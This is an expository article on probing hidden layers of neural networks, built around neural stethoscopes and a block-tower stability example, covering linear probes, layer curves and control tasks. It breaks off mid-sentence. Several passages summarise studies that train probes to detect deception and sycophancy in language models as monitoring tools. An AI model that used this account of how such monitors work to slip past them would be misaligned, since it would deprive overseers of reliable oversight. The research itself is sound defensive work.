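# Neural stethoscopes and concept-based analysis: finding out what a network's intermediate layers represent

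## Hidden layers, concepts and the questions probing asks

Probing and concept-based analysis are methods for finding out what a neural network represents internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the network's answers are right often enough. Engineers design the training procedure but do not specify what the trained network should compute to reach its answers, and nobody can work this out by looking at the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, call the difference between what networks can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap". Researchers use probing to try to narrow this gap. They record the numbers a network computes internally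 for many inputs, label each input with a property people can name, and check whether the recorded numbers predict the label.

Much of the interest in looking inside a network comes from people who must decide whether it is fit to release. Tests of its answers cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give identical answers through very different computations, one using features that hold up generally and the other using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The difference may appear only after release, when the inputs change. Looking inside might reveal it sooner, though how much this can establish depends heavily on the study's design.

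### Layers, activations and latent spaces

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation for that input, or its representation of the input. The middle layers are called "hidden" because their activations are not part of the network's output. Anyone who has the weights can still record all of these activations, though someone who can only query a finished product usually can't.

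If a layer produces 1,000 numbers, each activation is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The layer's latent space is the space of all activations it can produce. Researchers often work with directions in this space. If activations for pictures of striped things lie mostly to one side and activations for other pictures mostly to the other, the direction that separates them is a concept vector for "striped". A concept, in this literature, is a property that people can name and label in the input. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, lists the usual kinds for images: the scene, whole objects, parts such as a head or a leg, materials, textures and colours. The interesting concepts are mostly ones that the network does not output. For example, an inspector may want to know whether a network that outputs only the locations of pedestrians also represents their legs.

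Networks sometimes represent concepts they were not trained to identify. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a 2017 network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and did so as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time.

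Written as a function, a network f maps an input x to an answer y. A researcher can cut it at any layer into two parts. The encoder is everything up to the cut and turns the input into an activation z. The decoder is everything after the cut and turns z into the answer:

z = enc(x), and f(x) = dec(z).

The cut is only a way of describing the network. As long as it severs every path from input to output, the decoder has access to the input only through z, so the output cannot depend on any information that z has lost. A probe is a small extra model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from z while the main network stays fixed. In effect, it is a second decoder attached at the same place.

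### Where the methods came from

According to Barez and colleagues, language-processing researchers were already training classifiers on hidden layers in 2015 to see whether they could recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached one to every layer of several small networks and tracked the results through training. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues matched single filters in image networks to a catalogue of labelled visual concepts. A concept can also involve many units, and in 2018 two groups, Ruth Fong with Andrea Vedaldi and Been Kim with colleagues, described concepts as vectors across units. Schwalbe treats those two papers as the cornerstones of the field. *Neural Stethoscopes* by Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) combined probing with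 two older training techniques. A stethoscope is a probe whose error signal can also flow back into the main network, scaled by a weight λ. When λ is zero, the probe only analyses the layer; a positive λ promotes the property in that layer, and a negative λ suppresses it. Fuchs, Groth and colleagues acknowledged that most of these methods already existed, and their contribution was to unite them in one formula. Probes have since become some of the most widely used tools in interpretability research.

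### The block towers

Fuchs and colleagues tested their stethoscope on a network that receives a picture of a single stack of blocks and must predict whether it will fall. The task is a good running example because its rules are unusually clear, and physics determines both the right answer and a tempting but wrong way to reach it. The group revised the work the following year as *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2019).

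Whether a tower stands depends on its interfaces, the places where one block rests on another. A tower is globally stable, and therefore stands, if at every interface the centre of mass of everything above lies over the area where the two blocks touch. It is locally stable if, at every interface, the centre of mass of just the block immediately above lies over that area. Checking local stability means treating each block as though nothing were stacked on top of it, so the result doesn't determine whether the tower stands.

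A tower of three identical cubes, each one unit wide, can have one of the two properties without the other. If each cube sits 0.4 units to the right of the one below, every cube would rest safely on its own, since its centre is less than half a width from the centre of its support. But the upper two cubes together have their centre of mass 0.6 units to the right of the bottom cube's centre, past its edge at 0.5, so the tower falls. If the middle cube instead sits 0.6 units to the right of the bottom one, it would topple on its own. But with the top cube centred only 0.2 units to the right of the bottom cube's centre, the centre of mass of the upper two is at 0.4, and the tower stands.

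The dataset contains 4,000 simulated towers, 1,000 for each of the four possible combinations of local and global stability, labelled A to D. The researchers rendered every tower from 16 camera angles, which gives 64,000 images, and varied block colours, textures and lighting at random. Combinations A and D form the easy subset, in which local and global stability agree, while B and C form the hard subset, in which they disagree. A network that predicted global stability from local stability alone would therefore score 100% on easy towers and 0% on hard ones.

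The network was Inception-v4, an image classifier that had the best results on this task at the time. The table shows the percentage of test images for which it correctly predicted whether the tower would fall, after training on each of three selections of towers.

| Kind | Locally | Globally | Subset | Trained on all | Trained on easy only | Trained on hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stable | stable | easy | 99 | 98 | 35 |
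| B | stable | unstable | hard | 94 | 65 | 67 |
| C | unstable | stable | hard | 94 | 68 | 34 |
| D | unstable | unstable | easy | 97 | 97 | 66 |
| Average | | | | 96 | 82 | 51 |

### What an accuracy figure leaves open

The network averages 96% accuracy, but its error rate is 2% on easy towers, where local stability matches whether the tower stands, and 6% on hard ones, where it doesn't. All four kinds of tower were equally common in training, so local stability carried no information about whether a tower would stand. Fuchs and colleagues take the higher error rate on hard towers as a sign that local stability influences the prediction anyway.

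That is plausible, but the 6% and 2% alone do not prove it. Hard towers may be harder to judge from a picture, for instance because more of them are close to tipping. The network trained only on easy towers is better evidence. It made 13 times as many errors on hard towers as on easy ones, as one would expect if it had learned a cue that worked perfectly in training. But it still got about two thirds of the hard towers right. A network relying only on local stability would have got them all wrong, so this one must have learned something else as well.

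Local stability also predicted the answer perfectly for hard towers, but in reverse, and the network trained on them still performed at chance. The per-kind figures show that it predicted "unstable" for roughly two thirds of the towers of each kind. It seems more likely that the network failed to learn the task at all than that local stability misled it.

Newer and much larger models still have this problem. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text and answers in text, to judge simulated block towers. It reached 94% or 97% accuracy on new towers from the same simulator, depending on the training method, but only about 60% on 100 photographs of real wooden towers, which is below the human average. The simulator results alone would not have revealed this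 drop. Even perfect accuracy would not have shown what the model had learned. As Li and colleagues observe, a lookup table of move sequences can predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything one would call a model of the game.

Researchers had tried to learn more by finding which parts of the picture affected the answer. In earlier work on block towers, Oliver Groth and colleagues covered parts of each image and watched how the prediction changed. In 80% of cases, the region that mattered most lay in a box around the place where the tower gave way. This is encouraging, but a network that adds up centres of mass and one that detects overhanging blocks could both depend on that region. Fuchs and colleagues also cite a finding that one popular kind of attention map stays the same even when someone alters the image to confuse the classifier completely. These methods point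 to regions of the image, but what the network computes from those regions remained an open question.

### Four questions

Anyone who attaches a probe to a layer of the tower network, or of any other network, faces four questions:

1. Is the property decodable from this layer?
2. If it is, is that the network's doing or the probe's?
3. Does the network use the property?
4. Is using it right for the task?

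A property is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the layer's activations. The kind of probe has to be part of the definition, for a reason that Alain and Bengio set out using information theory. Write H(Y | z) for the uncertainty that remains about a property Y once z is known. Each layer computes its activation from the one before, so along the network this uncertainty can stay level or grow, but never shrink:

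H(Y | x) ≤ H(Y | z₁) ≤ H(Y | z₂) ≤ …

No layer holds more information about the tower than the input image does, but the form of the information matters. For example, a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code keeps all the information in the photograph, but a person could not quickly recognise the lion from it. Layers can rearrange information so that a simple function can extract it. A successful linear probe therefore shows that a property is easy to extract with a linear function. A failed probe shows less, because the property may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

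A probe is itself a trained model, so it may succeed because of its own capacity to fit the labels rather than because of structure in the representation. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls the difficulty of telling these apart the "attribution problem". Li and colleagues argue that if the probe can be any function, almost any network contains almost any model of the world, so they require it to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. A probe's success may also be due to the input data, so on their definition a network has learned a representation only if no equally simple function of the raw input would give the same result.

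The towers show why that clause is needed, because stability can be easy to read from a network that was never trained to judge it. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that linear probes could read stability from every part of their model even before it was trained on towers, probably because a small set of pixels along the horizontal centre line of their images reveals whether a tower is stable. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Human Stability Judgments are Mimicked by Deep Nets Never Trained to Judge Stability*, used a linear classifier to read the stability of towers from a network trained only to name 1,000 kinds of object.

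A probe can therefore decode a property that the network does not use. A network uses a property if changing that property inside the network changes what the network does. An activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that a probe can find but no later layer draws on. In the model that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues studied, the probes read stability far more accurately than the untrained model's own answers reported it. Information about stability was present throughout the model's layers, but the model made poor use of it in its answers. To show that a network uses a property, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the property from the activations and checking whether the answers change. The error rates in the table suggest that local stability affects the tower network's output, but they are measured from outside the network, so they do not show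 at which layer or in what form it has this effect.

Whether a network ought to use a property depends on the task and can't be settled by measuring the network. For block towers, the answer comes from physics. Fuchs and colleagues call local stability a nuisance factor, which the network would do better to ignore, and the location of the interface where the tower gives way a complementary factor, which should help. Few tasks have a theory that gives such a clear answer. For a driving system, Schwalbe suggests checking against general knowledge, such as that eyes usually belong to something that can move, which is sensible but has exceptions. The training data can't settle the question either. Within the easy subset, local stability perfectly predicts whether a tower will stand, and only someone who already knows how towers fall would think to look for towers where it doesn't.

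## Reading a property from a frozen layer

The question of whether a property can be decoded from a layer takes the least compute of the four to answer, because the network stays frozen and only the probe needs training. Belinkov (2021) calls the basic idea simple in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method's use in language processing. However, each step involves choices that can change the result.

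### The procedure

1. Label the inputs. The researcher collects inputs, usually hundreds or thousands, and marks each one as having the property or lacking it.
2. Record the activations. Each input goes through the frozen network once, and the researcher stores the list of numbers that the chosen layer produces.
3. Fit the probe. On one part of the data, the researcher finds the probe weights that best predict the labels from the stored lists.
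4. Test the probe on held-out data, which are labelled inputs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat at the other layers, with a new probe for each. Plotting the test scores against depth gives a layer curve.

Labelling is probably the step where most can go wrong, because a probe will use anything that separates the two groups. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer language model. They gave the model 306 true statements twice, once after telling it that it was an honest assistant and once after telling it that it was a deceptive one. They cut the last five words of each statement, so that it could still have ended in the truth or in a lie, and recorded activations only from the remaining words. They left out the instruction's activations because it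 contains the word "deceptive", which a probe could simply have learned to detect. The remaining words are the same in both versions, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. The design is careful, but it doesn't show what that difference represents. It might be something like an intention to deceive, or only a trace of the word "deceptive" that the model carries forward.

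In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, using examples written by another model, GPT-4o. In the first examples, words such as "minor" or "trivial" too often revealed the correct label. The group therefore changed how it generated the examples and discarded those that a classifier could sort just from which words they contained.

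Storing the activations in step 2 saves a lot of time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, an image classifier, but could read stored activations back at 6,000 a second. However, the first layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million numbers per image, and a probe with a weight for every number and class takes up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio kept only 1,000 randomly chosen numbers from each layer of that network. In ResNet-50 they reduced each channel, the output of one filter across the whole image, to a single number. Using fewer numbers also makes it harder for a probe to memorise its training labels, and memorising them would make the measurement meaningless.

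In step 4, related inputs have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. The block-tower dataset has 16 pictures of every tower, and if some were in the training data and others in the test data, a probe could score well by recognising individual towers. Even a clean split only tests the probe on more data of the same kind. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out statements, meaning it always scored a deceptive example above an honest one. On role-play dialogues, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie, its AUROC fell to 0.706.

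### Two ways to choose a direction

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation z by a weight and adds up the results. This gives a score, w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, and the probe classifies the property as present if the score is above a threshold. The weights w form a direction in the latent space, so fitting a linear probe also produces a concept vector. Researchers mostly choose w in one of two ways.

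Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

p(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the number b sets where the probability crosses one half. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, a measure of error that grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong:

L(w, b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(zᵢ))].

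Here yᵢ is 1 if input i has the property and 0 if it doesn't. No formula gives the best w directly, so a computer approaches it in small steps. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, which means the search can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

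The difference-of-means method needs no search. It takes the average activation with the property, μ⁺, and the average without it, μ⁻, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Two inputs with the concept give the activations (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two without it give (1, 0) and (0, 1). The averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and their difference is w = (2, 1). The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages, (1.5, 1), which is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. A new activation (2, 0.5) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, which is above the threshold, so it counts as "present".

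Logistic regression gives a different answer for the same four points. If the penalty on large weights is very light, its direction is close to (1, 1), with a threshold of 2.5 on the sum of the two numbers. This boundary leaves the widest gap between the groups.

| Activation | Concept | Score with w = (2, 1), threshold 4 | Score with w = (1, 1), threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | present | 7 | 4 |
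| (2, 2) | present | 6 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | absent | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | absent | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | new | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Both probes classify the four training points perfectly, but the new activation lies exactly on the second probe's boundary, where the probability is one half. The directions differ because the two points within each group differ from each other only along (1, −1). Logistic regression discounts directions in which activations vary within a group, and taking the (1, −1) part out of (2, 1) leaves a multiple of (1, 1). *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, a 2014 note, gives the general relation for an idealised case. If the activations in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance matrix C, which describes how they spread, logistic regression arrives at

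w = C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

which is the difference of means corrected for the spread. The two directions are always less than 90 degrees apart. In the example they are about 18 degrees apart.

The correction helps tell the groups apart, but it can turn the probe away from the direction that represents the concept. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark describe this problem in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. In the example, (2, 1) would be the truth direction and (1, −1) the unrelated one. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which avoids interference from the unrelated feature. The difference of means recovers the truth direction, but only if the unrelated feature is equally common in both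 groups. If it is more common among the true statements, the difference of means will include it as well.

Marks and Tegmark found the two kinds of probe about equally accurate, and the differences in Bajwa and Poesio's results are fairly small. On conversations unlike the training data, their best logistic-regression probe for high-stakes situations had an AUROC of 0.774 and their best difference-of-means probe 0.737. For deception, the figures were 0.722 and 0.696. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim, a difference-of-means probe had the highest AUROC, 0.879.

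### From tokens to a whole text

The tower network produces one activation per layer for each picture. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one activation per layer for each token. A researcher who wants a single verdict on a text has to pool the activations or their scores. The simplest rule is to average, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write for a text of n tokens as

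score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·zⱼ.

Other rules take the highest token score or only the score of the last token. An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns the weights jointly with the rest of the probe. In its basic form, it has a second trained vector q and gives token j the weight exp(q·zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·zₖ), so tokens whose activations have a larger dot product with q count for more.

Whether a concept counts as present in a message can depend on whether the token scores are averaged or the maximum is taken. If a message's three tokens score 1, 7 and 2.5 and the threshold is 4, the concept counts as absent by the average, which is 3.5, but present by the maximum, which is 7. In practice, each rule needs its own threshold.

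The best rule depends on where in the text the evidence is. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on Llama-3.3-70B. The three that use every token worked best, while the last-token probe did consistently badly. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Bajwa and Poesio saw the same for high-stakes conversations but the opposite for sycophancy. Their sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and usually differed only in the final word, such as the name of the country a city is in. Averaging diluted that word with the words the replies shared, and the averaging probes ranked last. Very long inputs make dilution worse and have led to probe designs that matter mainly for monitoring deployed models.

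### Alain and Bengio's layer curves

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. They trained each probe to predict the same classes as the network itself. With more than two classes, the probe has one row of weights per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b),

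where h is the layer's activation. The network's own final stage has the same form, so each probe shows how well the network could classify if it had to stop at that layer and answer with a linear classifier.

The smallest example in "Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" is a network for recognising handwritten digits, with probes before and after every operation. Before training, when its weights were still random, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network. Random layers can already rearrange an image in a way that helps a linear classifier, so a good probe score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. After training, the error fell at every step with one small exception.

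ResNet-50 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 16 blocks of layers. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of images wrong, barely better than guessing. The error was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last, so most of the improvement came in the second half of the network. The error rose only once, from 76% to 77%. Inception v3 showed a similarly smooth improvement with depth.

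A linear function can extract the answer more easily from deeper layers, even though those layers can't add information about it. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regard the gradual improvement across the earlier layers as a by-product, and its regularity surprised them.

They also used probes to find a fault. They built a 128-layer network for digit recognition, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained, and the fault was not visible in its falling error. The probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half. Its weights were not zero, so looking at them would not have revealed the fault either.

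Later work on language models has found that performance does not always rise through to the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the activations of every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the model's training objective. Much of the contrast with Alain and Bengio's results is probably because their probes predicted what the networks had been trained to predict, while these tasks differed from the models' training. This difference matters when probing for a property other than the network's own output.

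### The analytic stethoscope

Fuchs and colleagues trained the tower network only to predict global stability. They then attached stethoscopes at several depths and trained them on three tasks: global stability, local stability, and the interface at which an unstable tower gives way. These were "analytic" stethoscopes, which have λ = 0 and so leave the main network unchanged.

The stethoscope is a two-layer network. The first layer applies a simple nonlinear function and the second gives the answer, so unlike a linear probe, the stethoscope can pick up properties that no single direction represents. Alain and Bengio had considered probes with several layers but thought them premature, because fitting them is no longer a convex problem. A more powerful probe also makes it harder to tell the probe's contribution from the network's, a problem that control experiments address. For the tower results,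 "decodable" means decodable by a small two-layer network.

Comparing layers fairly is difficult because they differ in size. An ordinary probe has more weights on a large layer than on a small one, so it might do better there for that reason alone. Alain and Bengio's solution for Inception v3, keeping 1,000 random numbers per layer, has the opposite fault. In one layer they kept 1,000 out of 426,320 numbers, in others 1,000 out of about 4,000, and they acknowledged that this gave the smaller layers an unfair advantage. Fuchs and colleagues wanted a probe that has the same capacity everywhere and still reaches every unit. They connected the layer to the stethoscope through a sparse matrix M, one in which most entries are fixed at zero:

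z′ = Mz + b.

The matrix M turns an activation z of any length into a shorter list z′ of fixed length. M has the same number of trainable entries for every layer, and at least as many as the largest layer has units. These entries are divided equally among the rows, and each column has at least one, so every unit in the layer feeds into the stethoscope. For example, with 12 trainable entries and a z′ of length 4, each row would have 3 trainable entries. In a layer of 12 units, each unit would feed into one element of z′, and in a layer of 6 units, each could feed into two. The probes then have the same number of weights, but they may not be able to compute all the same things, since units in a large layer have fewer connections to the probe.

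On test data with equal numbers of all four kinds of tower, local stability, global stability and the place where the tower gives way all became more readable as the activations passed through Inception-v4. Local stability was most readable after the layer labelled 7a, near the end of the network, and less so afterwards, while the other two properties continued to become more readable.

Fuchs and colleagues conjectured from this that local stability is a nuisance factor for the task and that the site of the failure is a complementary one. This is plausible because training rewarded the network only for predicting whether towers fall, so one would expect it to keep whatever helps with that easily readable up to the output. The site of the failure stayed readable in this way, but local stability didn't. The result also agrees with the physics.

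But the curve would look much the same for a property that the network needs. A network that adds two numbers has to compute the carry to get the sum but doesn't need it afterwards, so the accuracy of a probe for the carry could rise and then fall. Accuracy is likely to decline somewhat towards the end for any property that is independent of the answer. The four kinds of tower were equally common, so if the final layer represented only "stands" or "falls", a probe for local stability could do no better than chance. The site of the failure, by contrast, is related to the answer, because only towers that fall have one.

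Lower readability also doesn't mean that the information is gone or has no effect. In another experiment, Fuchs and colleagues trained the network to hide local stability from a stethoscope. When they froze the network and kept training the stethoscope, it recovered its usual accuracy. The tower network's higher error rate on hard towers also suggests that local stability influenced its answers, even if it was less readable in the last layers. The group presented the nuisance claim as a conjecture, then tested it by intervening on the network. They also warned that the analysis is specific to this architecture and that results might be very different in others, such as networks with residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total instead of replacing what came before.

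### What a layer curve can and cannot show

A layer curve can show that a property becomes readable between the input and a given depth. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes that predict how many tokens a language model, Qwen3-4B, still has to write when answering a maths problem. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens. A probe on layer 0, which represents the current token before the model has processed it, did far worse than one with access to all layers. The current token alone is therefore not enough to predict the remaining length well, and the prediction must depend on something the model computes from the context.

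The exact layer at which a probe performs best is less informative than it looks. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes for false answers worked best around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, and at layers 15 and 17 on two others. On a fourth, synthetic set, the peak moved to layer 28, but only because several late layers tied at an AUROC of 1.000 and the choice among them was arbitrary. The peak can also be uninformative when a curve is flat and noisy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports curves for five properties in one small model. One rises to the deepest layer and another peaks in the middle. A third, for whether the model answers obscure questions correctly, is so flat that almost any layer could be the best, and the paper draws no conclusion about depth from it.

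The best layer also depends on the setup. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for their high-stakes probes, 39% of the way through the network. Bajwa and Poesio used the same training data and arrived at layer 20 of 32, or 63%. The two groups differed in model size, kind of probe and measure of success, so these results can't establish which difference changed the best layer.

How probe performance changes across layers can also vary between models of about the same size. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a maths question has no possible answer. In Qwen-7B, the AUROC reached 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and fell to 0.845 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC stayed close to its peak through the last layer. Results from Qwen-7B alone might have suggested that language models generally lose some of this information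 by the last layer.

A high point on the curve doesn't show that the layer computed the property or that the network uses it. Modern language models have residual connections, so whatever an early layer adds to the running total can remain readable many layers later. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model whose accuracy hardly changed between layers 36 and 76. Bajwa and Poesio tried both reading and intervening on the same model. Their high-stakes probe read best at layer 20, but when they added the corresponding direction to the activations, the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether a text was high-stakes shifted most at layers 6 to 10. The peak of the reading curve was therefore at least ten layers later than the best place to intervene.

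## Control experiments on the probe itself

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network, researchers train the same probe on different labels or different inputs and compare the scores.

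### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 language model. Its layer 0 turns each word into a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, and two further layers add information from the surrounding words. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags. A probe might succeed because ELMo places nouns and verbs in different regions of its latent space, or because the probe identifies the word from its activation and outputs the tag that word usually had in the probe's training data.

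A control task measures how far a probe could get by memorising. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one tag at random and gives it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective everywhere. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

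selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

The table gives their percentages for three probes on ELMo's first contextual layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe could therefore have memorised the real tags, though this result doesn't prove that it did. The linear probe is easier to interpret, although 71.2% accuracy on random tags is still a lot of memorising for such a simple model. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units made a difference, but dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage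 memorising, made almost none.

A less selective probe is sometimes the better choice. On the harder task of finding which other word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for the nearest equivalent of a linear probe. The hidden-layer probe also scored 93.0% on the control version, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Hewitt and Liang still thought that the simpler probe probably couldn't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

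Selectivity also complicates the comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer may give higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to identify, not because it represents parts of speech better. Comparing the layers by accuracy alone would not distinguish these explanations.

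Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard check, and they take high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a control task tests for only one shortcut, and the researcher has to guess which one matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and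 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

Success on random labels can depend on the representation as well as the probe. To learn random tags, a probe must identify each word, and some representations make that much easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite.

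### Untrained networks and the raw input

Another control keeps the labels but replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. Alain and Bengio had already shown with a digit network that random layers can help a linear classifier. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's layer-0 word vectors through an untrained network of the same type, and a linear probe on the result tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network depended more on recognising individual words. The untrained network also did worse on finding which word each word depends on, at 79.9% compared with 84.5% for the second layer and 89.7% for the first.

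A researcher can also give the probe the raw input. This control matters for the block towers, since a small set of pixels can reveal whether a tower stands, and for parts of speech, since most words are nearly always the same part of speech. But the result depends heavily on the probe. Alain and Bengio's linear probe could do almost nothing with raw pixels, while a large enough probe would be another image classifier and might beat any layer of the network. It is therefore unclear what a comparison with the input can measure.

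### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that trying to separate the probe's contribution from the network's is based on a confusion. Their argument concerns a property T, a sentence S and the activations R that the network produces for S.

1. The aim of probing is to find out how much information R carries about T. The natural measure is mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), which is how much the uncertainty about T falls for someone who learns R.
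2. A probe can only underestimate this quantity, because its average error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than H(T | R). A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.
3. Computation can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
4. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could work back from R to S. Nothing is lost either, and I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
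5. The two quantities are therefore equal. A perfect probe measures how much a sentence reveals about the property. That is a fact about language, and it would be the same for any network that keeps sentences distinct.

On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the representation encoding it. Control tasks also look misguided. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing a probe for its selectivity means choosing one that is bad at memorising, even though much of knowing a language is memorising words.

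The mathematics is sound, but it rests on the assumption that different inputs give different activations, which could fail for a layer that compresses its input heavily. Even then, a perfect probe would reveal only which inputs the layer had merged, much less than researchers hope to learn. The claim that probing aims to measure mutual information is more doubtful. Pimentel and colleagues themselves acknowledged that many researchers care about how easy information is to extract, and urged the field to define ease of extraction properly.

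"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimate was 4.2% lower than for fastText. BERT's activations can't actually contain less information than fastText's vectors, because the word itself can in principle be recovered from them. The lower estimates arose because probes trained on limited data couldn't extract all the information. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT gave more information in all eleven languages, but at most 12% more.

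*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because either criterion is easy to game on its own. Two approaches published shortly before it include how hard the information is to extract in the measurement.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, asked how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations and the same probe, but only Alice has the labels. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so it takes 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8.

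Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, so its cost has to count as well. In the method that is easier to carry out, Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without any model, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

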